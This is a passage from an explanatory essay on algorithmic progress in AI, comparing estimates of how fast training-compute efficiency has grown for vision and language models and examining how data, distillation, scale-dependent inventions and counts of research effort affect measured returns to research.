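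*Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to results in the same field and found a halving time of nine months. Epoch AI gives the paper's estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), or 2.5-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6-fold). The two studies looked at largely the same history, so their different averages do not show that progress sped up between 2020 and 2022.

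*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate for language models, using data from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its number of adjustable parameters and the amount of text it learns from. It then adjusts the equation so that each parameter and each piece of text counts for more every year, at a constant exponential rate. A 2023 model would therefore perform like an older model that was larger and had more data. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of close to threefold a year. This much-quoted figure is very uncertain, and Ho reports a later calculation with updated data that puts the 95% interval at 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

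A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares this estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The essay argues that the three figures measure different things, since the one based on prices concerns the efficiency of running a finished model and the other two concern training. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for any particular rate, especially as Amodei's figure is a guess.

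### Estimates since 2025

Newer studies mostly give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the equation above to data on training compute, release dates and capability, measured on its common scale. Separating k from b is difficult because developers raised compute and improved software at the same time. The paper therefore estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe but different amounts of compute, so that any difference in capability within a family should come from compute alone. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models in each.

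The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out those that had learned from a larger model's output, b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency gain was therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. But the three families gave very different answers:

| Family | k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
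| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The estimate of software progress depends heavily on k. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Without better software, and with k at 0.168, that rise would have required e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times as much compute each year. If software supplied a factor of 6, growth in compute must have supplied the remaining 4.5 or so. With k at 0.12, extra compute raises capability less, so the same rise would have required 98 times as much compute each year. Dividing by the same 4.5 leaves a factor of 22 for software. The paper reports more doubt about the Llama 3.1 result than about the others, but no good reason to exclude it.

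The sixfold estimate is based on the most capable models, some of which ranked highest by using a great deal of compute with ordinary software. Using the models with the highest b instead gave ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 40-fold. According to Ho, two other approaches in the same work gave central estimates of 20-fold and 10-fold.

Aaron Scher's estimate is the highest of the recent ones. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025, drawing a separate line for each of many capability levels. On the median line, compute requirements fall 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. An average weighted by judgement gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. Overall, Scher expected a lower rate for the following year, about 20-fold, with an 80% interval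 from 2-fold to 200-fold.

As its title says, Scher's estimate is of "catch-up" progress. The trend line for each capability level starts with the first model to reach it, whose developers may have used compute freely to get there first. Others can then reach the same level with much less compute, partly by training on the output of better models. This is the right measure for predicting how soon a smaller company can match today's best model, but it may overstate how much the leaders' own efficiency improves, which is more relevant to research productivity.

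One of the lower recent estimates comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who used a statistical model and found 3-fold growth a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 40-fold, according to Ho. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though Ho warns that these numbers might change from day to day. To check this, Ho compares GPT-3, released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that used about the same training compute and scores much higher on the MMLU exam. The comparison suggests growth of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

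| Estimate | Field | Gain per year | Interval | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Images | 1.7× | – | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Images | 2.5× | 1.8–6× (80%) | 9 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Language | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | 8 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Language | 6× | 1–50× (95%, all families) | 5 months |
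| Scher for MIRI, 2025, overall guess | Language | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 3 months |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | Language | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 4 months |

A rare account from inside a leading AI company points towards the higher figures. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high.

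### Why the estimates differ

Errors of the kind Kaplan describes can push an estimate either way. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the error cancels, because only the growth of compute matters. If they overestimate recent models by more than older ones, they credit too much progress to compute and too little to software. In the Rosetta Stone calculation, a year's progress was worth a 26-fold increase in compute. If compute actually grew threefold a year instead of 4.5-fold, software progress would be about ninefold instead of sixfold. If a company's training compute did not grow at all while its models improved at the same rate, all 26-fold would be software progress.

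Because so few models have usable compute figures, a single pair of models can also produce an absurd growth rate. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The gap reflects the two companies' different starting points. Treating it as one month of software progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, over a year.

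This example also shows the problem with treating all companies alike. Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so everyone has equally good software at any moment. Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If that refers to the logarithmic rate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year.

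If companies with better software also tend to have more compute, a researcher who assumes equal software will underestimate software progress. Suppose one company uses ten times as much compute as another, and its model is 0.5 units more capable. With a true k of 0.168, compute accounts for 0.39 units of the difference and better software accounts for the rest. A researcher who attributes all 0.5 units to compute gets a k of 0.22, which lowers the estimate of software progress from sixfold a year to less than threefold. If the heaviest users of compute have the worst software, the estimate is too high instead. Software probably differs a lot between companies. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), although it cannot see their figures.

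The estimates also differ because the studies treat post-training differently. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further (post-training), for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems correctly. The 2024 language study covered only pretraining. The three 2025 studies include some gains from post-training, but nobody outside the companies has enough data on post-training compute to measure those gains properly. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

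The few available figures suggest that leaving out post-training omits large gains. Ho lists estimates that single post-training techniques improved performance as much as multiplying compute by 5 to 30 would have, and that early reasoning models matched the effect of about 10 times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic once informally estimated post-training progress at threefold a year, but didn't give its reasoning. If pretraining and post-training each independently triple efficiency every year, the gains multiply to ninefold a year, close to Ho's best guess.

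Finally, developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much on other tasks. A small recent model may then match an older, larger one on the benchmark but not in practical use, which would make the estimate of algorithmic progress too high. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

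These problems make it hard to defend any single number. A rate of several-fold a year still seems likely, since methods with different weaknesses produce estimates in that range. Even at Ho's lower bound of 2-fold a year, efficiency would double twice as fast as chip density did in the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied.

### Is progress speeding up?

The estimates in the table rise from top to bottom, but this may not mean that progress has accelerated, because the studies measure different things. The early rows describe image recognition and the later ones language, and the later studies count some post-training. The later studies also cover shorter periods, which matters if progress comes in jumps. If efficiency grew threefold every year, plus a single tenfold jump when reasoning models arrived, the average growth would be 3.8-fold a year over ten years that include the jump,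 and 9.5-fold a year over two. Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025, and the first reasoning models came out in the middle of that period.

Finding a trend requires applying the same measure to different periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for capabilities. Its fitted line for the best models steepens in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. This evidence of acceleration is weaker than it appears, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. The increase also falls just short of the twofold threshold the paper had set for calling a change an acceleration.

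If the bend is real, software progress accelerated much more than capabilities did, because compute explains most of the slow growth in capabilities before the break but much less of the fast growth after it. A rough calculation, with k at 0.168 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year throughout, gives software gains of about 1.8-fold a year before the break and 13-fold a year after it, more than a fourfold rise in the logarithmic growth rate. For software progress to have stayed at 1.8-fold a year, compute would have had to grow more than 30-fold a year after April 2024, but Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

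Reasoning models complicate measures of algorithmic efficiency, which count only training compute. A model that scores higher because it uses more compute to answer each question therefore appears to have better algorithms. Training a model to use that extra compute well is a real advance, but part of the improvement comes from using more compute every time the model runs.

Other data support the view that progress sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models. A separate Epoch AI analysis compared how well different curves fit four measures of capability from 2023 onwards, and three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast. This is evidence against a jump with no lasting change in the rate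 of progress, at least for capabilities.

Since then, progress at the frontier has been steady. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150 in Epoch AI's data. It kept rising at that rate until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Unless the growth of training compute changed a great deal, this suggests that software progressed at a roughly constant rate over those two years, and faster than before 2024.

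AI companies sped up at different times. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, and the industry's best score did not accelerate twice. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was simply a delayed benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A competing explanation is that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also studied.

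The strongest apparent evidence of a further acceleration comes from pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models before any post-training. Lower loss means that a model predicts text better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

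A larger training run also lowers loss, so a fall in loss does not by itself show a gain in efficiency. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a sudden improvement in research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its accumulated improvements and increase compute in quick succession. If so, OpenAI's researchers were finding improvements faster than the slow years suggest, but more slowly than the fast months suggest. Deciding between these accounts would require knowing how much training compute was used for each point.

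The benchmark-based indices show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the text they produce while working on a problem. If so, a model could predict text much better without a proportionate gain on tests that reward long reasoning.

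Loss also misses progress that benchmarks capture. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. About half of these models' recent improvement therefore came from something other than better text prediction, most likely post-training and longer reasoning. If leading companies' models behave similarly, software progress could continue at around half its former pace after the loss curve flattened, and a larger training run could steepen the curve without any change in software progress.

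## How much of the efficiency gain comes from new algorithms?

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, are both Transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. If efficiency had grown tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, whose best guess is a tenfold yearly gain, doubts that the differences between the two designs can account for so much. Ho suggests two other sources, better training data and a few older inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow. Either could raise efficiency quickly without a steady supply of new algorithms.

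### Growth without new ideas

A new training method that always needs a quarter of the compute the old one needed gives a fourfold efficiency gain at every scale. Other methods, called scale-dependent innovations, give larger efficiency gains as training compute increases.

The main example is the Transformer itself, which replaced the LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares the words in a passage with each other directly. In experiments that Epoch AI summarises, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Compute rose 30-fold between these two points, and the gain rose about 4.1-fold. If the gain follows a power of compute, the exponent is

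ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln 30 = 0.42

Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by 10^0.42, or 2.6. Leading developers raised training compute about 4.2-fold a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown 1.8-fold a year even if nobody had improved the architecture after 2017. Anyone who measured efficiency relative to the LSTM would have recorded this as 80% annual progress in algorithms.

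The growing gain reflects a difference in the slopes of two scaling curves. As training compute F increases, a model's loss L falls towards a floor E:

L − E = a F^(−α)

A larger α means a steeper curve. The efficiency gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's compute at the same loss. This gain is proportional to F^(α_new/α_old − 1), where F is the compute of the new method. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The fitted slopes were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which gives an exponent of 0.39, close to the 0.42 from the two points.

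Most statistical estimates of software progress assume that the efficiency gain does not depend on scale. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation C = k ln F + b and assumes that better software can raise b but not k, which makes the gain the same at every scale. The paper acknowledges that software might raise k instead, but leaves that case to future work.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers a hypothetical case in which developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards only increase the size of their training runs. It argues that if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the usual method records an extra tenfold gain although no algorithm got better. A commenter is not sure about this, because the data after 2018 include models with similar compute but different dates, and if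 the later ones were no better, the method should find no progress. The objection is fair in principle, but as the commenter concedes, compute and date rose together so closely that the data separate their effects poorly.

### Rerunning a decade of inventions

Researchers can separate the effect of new algorithms from the effect of more compute by training an old method and a new one with the same compute today. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used such experiments to look for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the standard estimate implies for language models between 2012 and 2023.

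The researchers started with a very small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains from the modern components were small. They were 17% for a newer activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input), 44% for a newer way of representing word order, and less than 5% for a change in how the learning rate varies during training. The largest gains, each a little under twofold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each step instead of after it, and from the Adam optimiser, a rule for adjusting the parameters.

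Combining these components helped less than the separate results suggest. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that reverting four of them at once would cause a 3.43-fold loss of efficiency, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a loss of only 1.33-fold. Reverting a single component can make it look more important than it is, because the rest of the design has been adapted to it. Combining the gains inventors report for their own work will therefore exaggerate total progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that those reported gains tend to be higher than later measurements by others.

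Some inventions were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other papers. The most important was the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only part of its network for each word. They credited it with a twofold gain. Together, the inventions they measured or looked up accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

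They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found the difference in slope described above. A Transformer with the older components had nearly the same slope as a modern one, so the improvements to Transformers since 2017 did not become more valuable with scale, at least within the range tested.

Gundlach and colleagues found one more scale-dependent change, this time by calculation. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. By the paper's formula, Chinchilla's recommendation is about 1.2 times as efficient as OpenAI's at 10^20 operations and about 7 times as efficient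 at 10^23.

The total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 operations, the paper's figure for the 2025 frontier. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 846-fold and the Chinchilla rebalancing for nearly 10-fold. Together they make up 91% of the progress, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.5. For the period up to 2023, the same method gives a 6,930-fold gain, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain.

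According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, the same inventions would have produced a 155-fold gain, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

The measured rate also depends on which method is used as the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in using progressively more compute, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because every model in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

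### Extrapolating five orders of magnitude

The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the Transformer experiments less than 10^18, but the conclusions drawn from them are about training runs of 10^23 operations. When results are extrapolated that far, a small change in slope has a very large effect, as two descriptions of the LSTM results show. Epoch AI puts the 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16 operations, while Forethought gives a gain of about 6-fold at 10^15 and 28-fold at around 10^17. The next table extends a straight line through each pair of points on logarithmic axes.

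| Training compute | Transformer's gain, from Epoch AI's points | Transformer's gain, from Forethought's points |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3× | 6× |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26× | 19× |
| 10^17 | 43× | 28× |
| 10^20 | 760× | 280× |
| 10^23 | 14,000× | 2,800× |

The two lines differ by a factor of 1.5 at the edge of the experiments and 5 at the frontier. A more careful test in a later version of the paper gives a total gain of 3,360-fold up to 2023, but if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The close match with the earlier 22,000-fold estimate is therefore weak evidence that the list of inventions is nearly complete.

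The slope might also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took years to find the best way to scale Transformers, and that hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs could shrink the gap. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether a model's design changes the slope. One on speech found that Transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs, while another found little difference between Transformers and a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

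The paper also appears to understate the effect of scale, because it treats the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant twofold. Forethought cites two later studies, one that puts the gain at 7-fold at 10^22 operations and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

The paper's list of inventions is also incomplete. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter thinks about doubles efficiency. One of the researchers replied that these techniques fall outside the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023.

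Scaling an old idea produces no gain when compute stands still, so it can explain little of the recent year of progress that Ho describes, when training compute was nearly flat. Developers found either new methods or better data in that time. The direct evidence that gains depend on scale is good for the Transformer at small scale, suggestive for the decade up to 2023, and thin since then.

### Is it the data?

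Ho thinks the best case for data comes from Beren Millidge, who has worked on training language models. Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Early models learned from almost uncurated web pages. Developers now filter those pages, pay experts to write worked answers, and have other models generate practice material for the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. Developers also spend heavily on this work. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

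This argument rests mainly on experience in the field rather than measurements. Millidge proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

In 2026, researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two, with between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different texts, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data.

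Multiplying these two figures overstates the combined gain. The newest recipe and data together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, not 44 times. That is a gain of 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimates, perhaps because the training runs were so small.

The result is also compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. The oldest recipe in the experiment, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the move to Transformers, the most important change in their analysis, had happened before the period began. The two studies also measure performance differently. Training on textbook-like pages can improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions without helping it much to predict ordinary web text.

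Some readers overlooked this difference and concluded that data must explain why the inventions Gundlach and colleagues had counted fell short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of about three. A co-author rejected that reading. The team measured loss, not performance on practical tasks, so they do not claim that data fills the gap or that their list explains the growth of AI capabilities in general. The co-author added that the main findings would stand even if the total had missed the earlier estimate by a factor of ten. The threefold gap therefore shows very little about data's contribution, which could be much larger for benchmark scores.

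Unlike the Transformer's advantage, the benefit of better data sometimes shrinks with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of the same sample. Their smallest models, with 15 million parameters, learned best from filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample once they had trained on it for long enough. Apparently, the low-quality text did large models little harm, and they still learned something from pages that the filters would have removed.

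If so, small experiments overstate how much filtering helps the largest models. But Mohri and colleagues predict that the complete archive will outperform a standard filtered version only once training uses about 10^30 operations. That is far more than the largest training runs use today, so filtering probably still helps. Their experiments cover only the selection of existing web pages, so they do not show whether material from experts or from other models loses its value in the same way.

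### Distillation and the missing teacher

Developers can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". The student reaches a given level of performance with much less compute than it would need without the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which retained 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

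When one model is distilled from another, studies of efficiency usually count only the compute used to train the student, which overstates the gain. If the teacher took 100 units and the student 3, counting only the student gives a 33-fold gain, but the two together took 103 units, slightly more than the teacher alone. Distillation does save compute when one teacher has many students. With ten students, the total is 130 units, or 13 per student, a gain of nearly eightfold. The gain depends on how many students share the teacher, which companies seldom reveal.

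Distillation is also like the Transformer in that one idea can produce measured gains for years. When developers spend more compute on a better teacher, a student of the same size improves too, even if the technique has not changed. A study that leaves out the teacher's compute will measure this as growing efficiency, although it comes from more compute in a different training run.

This matters most for estimates of catch-up progress, where many of the efficient models are distilled. It probably matters less at the frontier, because a distilled model does not normally exceed its teacher's capabilities. Ho also points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation cannot explain all of it.

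### Whose output is it?

Suppose the Transformer had been the last new idea in machine learning, and the number of researchers had doubled every year since. On Gundlach and colleagues' figure, efficiency relative to the LSTM would still have grown by 63% a year, and growth per researcher would have halved every year. The later researchers would have contributed nothing, so their productivity would have been zero, but the data would show the familiar pattern of steady growth and rising effort.

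Some algorithmic innovations produce larger efficiency gains at larger scales. Forethought reports an extrapolated gain of about 91-fold for the Transformer at the scale of 2017, and by 2025 the gain was many times larger. Standard estimates spread that increase over the intervening years, so they credit it to researchers working in those years instead of those who developed the Transformer. This understates early research output and overstates later output, which can hide a decline in growth per researcher or make it look smaller than it is.

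Scale can matter just as much for estimates of r, the returns to research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues for yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research effort doubled every year, the same researchers and inventions would give a low naive estimate of r (0.6) with the small-scale rate and a high one (1.3) with the frontier rate.

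Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example of how the usual calculation can go wrong. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose that capability is

C = min(A, F) × F

Better algorithms then help only to the extent that there is enough compute to use them. Measured efficiency, C ÷ F, equals the smaller of A and F. If A stays at 100 while compute (F) rises from 10 to 50, measured efficiency rises fivefold although the algorithms have not changed. If compute then stays at 50, so does measured efficiency, even if researchers find better algorithms.

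However, Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why so many past gains depended on scale. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs, and little reason to look for ones that make small runs more efficient. If compute stopped growing, they might focus on small-scale efficiency and make more progress than the historical record at fixed compute would suggest.

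Later researchers also deserve some credit for scaling. A Transformer with the software of 2017 could not have run on tens of thousands of chips. Gundlach and colleagues note that many techniques barely reduce the number of operations but make training more stable or make very large runs possible. According to figures collected by the commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a language model in 2019 used 30% of the theoretical speed of a single chip, and Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 used 39% of the theoretical speed of 32,000 chips. Coordinating so many chips normally wastes much of their capacity, so engineers had to work hard just to keep that share from falling. Algorithmic efficiency is measured in operations, so almost none of this work counts as output, even though the engineers' salaries may well count as research effort.

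Counting only new architectures would understate the gains from research. Selecting, writing and testing training data is also research by any reasonable definition. In the 2026 experiment, efficiency grew 1.24-fold a year from better model recipes alone and 1.57-fold when data improved as well. A study that left out the gains from data but included data workers in its measure of effort would therefore find about half the logarithmic growth, and about half the r. A study that includes those gains must also include the cost of producing them, such as the billions of dollars that AI companies now pay for data.

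## How should research effort be counted?

Estimating research productivity requires growth rates for both efficiency and research effort, and effort is at least as hard to measure. Research effort in machine learning has doubled every 13 months or every ten years, depending on how it is counted.

A count of researchers can be incomplete as long as it always includes the same share of them. If it always includes one in five, it grows at the same rate as the whole workforce, so r and the percentage fall in growth per researcher are both correct. If the share rises, measured effort grows faster than actual effort, which makes r too low and the fall in growth per researcher too steep. If the share shrinks, both errors are reversed.

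### Authors and papers

The number of different people who published on a topic in a given period is the easiest count to obtain. Erdil and colleagues used this count of unique authors for four kinds of software, with data from OpenAlex, a database that labels papers by subject. Their results also show how fast the author counts grew, because the naive estimate of r equals the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months and the naive r was 1.45, so the number of authors must have doubled about every 13 months (9 × 1.45). The table lists the four author counts next to the paper counts from earlier sections.

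| Count | Period | Doubles about every |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, computer vision with deep learning | 2012–2022 | 13 months |
| Authors, reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 18 months |
| Machine learning papers posted each month | to 2023 | 23 months |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1987–2024 | 6.5 years |
| Authors, SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 8 years |
| Authors, linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 9.5 years |
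| Artificial intelligence papers in Web of Science | five decades | 10 years |

An author count gives a student with one paper the same weight as someone who has worked on the topic full-time for years. It also rises when teams credit more people on each paper, even if nobody does more research. Paper counts, by contrast, miss the extra work when each paper takes more people.

For science as a whole, it has mattered little whether effort is counted in papers or authors. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was very stable during the 20th century and has risen only slightly since. Machine learning may be different, because the average number of authors on a NeurIPS paper roughly tripled while the number of papers grew 50-fold. Authorships therefore grew about 150-fold, doubling every five years, while papers doubled every six and a half. The number of distinct people probably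 grew more slowly than authorships, since one person can appear on many papers.

### Narrow and broad counts

The 13-month doubling time for computer vision comes from a narrow definition of a researcher. Erdil and his co-authors counted only people who had published papers that OpenAlex labels as both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Few papers fitted both labels in 2012, when AlexNet had just won the ImageNet contest, so the count started near zero and grew nearly 600-fold in ten years. Someone who had worked on image recognition since 2002 and switched to neural networks in 2014 would count as a new researcher, although the number of people working on image recognition had not changed.

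Early growth rates are high partly because the field starts small. If a field starts with 10 people and gains 100 every year, it grows 11-fold in its first year and by about 10% in its eleventh. Starting the comparison a few years later would reduce this distortion, but it would also discard data from an already short history.

The alternative is to count everyone in computer vision, including people who work on calibrating cameras or aligning medical scans, most of whom had no part in reducing the compute needed to train image classifiers. If their numbers grew more slowly than those of the relevant researchers, the broad count understates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too high. Erdil and his co-authors describe the same dilemma for chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who researches game-playing software.

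To see how much this matters, suppose a broader count of vision researchers rose tenfold between 2012 and 2022. Besiroglu found an increase of that size for computer vision, though possibly over different years. Efficiency doubled 13.3 times between 2012 and 2022.

| | Narrow count | Broad count (supposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in authors, 2012–2022 | 590× | 10× |
| Doublings of authors | 9.2 | 3.3 |
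| Naive r | 1.45 | 4.0 |
| β, with λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Fall in growth per author | 99.8% | 90% |

Growth per author falls steeply on both counts. Ideas also get harder to find on both, but much faster on the narrow one. Returns are not low on either count, since r would be below 1 only if the number of authors had doubled more often than every nine months. So for vision, the choice of count changes the size of the answers but not their direction. This result depends on very fast growth in efficiency. In a field with slower progress, r could easily be above 1 on one count and below 1 on the other.

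Researchers also can't determine the right count from the data. Ideally, they would try several and keep whichever best explains the history of efficiency, but Erdil and his co-authors had too few data points on vision to compare models this way. They say their results are sensitive to the choice of count.

### Staff and spending

Staff counts at leading AI companies include many of the people behind efficiency gains at the frontier, including engineers who never publish. But total headcount also includes salespeople and product teams, and companies seldom say how many of their employees do research. If the sales and product teams grow faster than the research staff, headcount overstates the growth of research effort.

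Staff counts for a new company have the same problem as counts for a new subfield. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so its count started near zero even though it included people who had been doing this research for years. Adding up the staff of all the leading companies removes transfers between them, but it still counts a professor who leaves a university for a company as additional effort, even if the professor keeps working on the same problem. For a period in which companies hired heavily from universities, a staff count will tend to make the estimate of r too low.

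Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, rather than by counting researchers. In principle this covers everyone the money pays for, whether or not they publish. It also gives more weight to better researchers, as long as they earn more.

The method works less well when a field's own wages rise quickly. Suppose spending on machine learning research quadruples while the pay of machine learning researchers doubles and that of graduates in general rises by 20%. Dividing by the general wage gives a 3.3-fold increase in effort, but the money buys only twice as many researchers of the same quality. Companies that compete for a limited supply of specialists drive up their price, and the calculation mistakes part of that increase for research. Again, r comes out too low. Spending on computers creates a further difficulty,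 since a dollar's worth of computing power grows every year while a dollar's worth of labour does not. (Compute for experiments is better treated as an input of its own.)

### Borrowed ideas and secret ones

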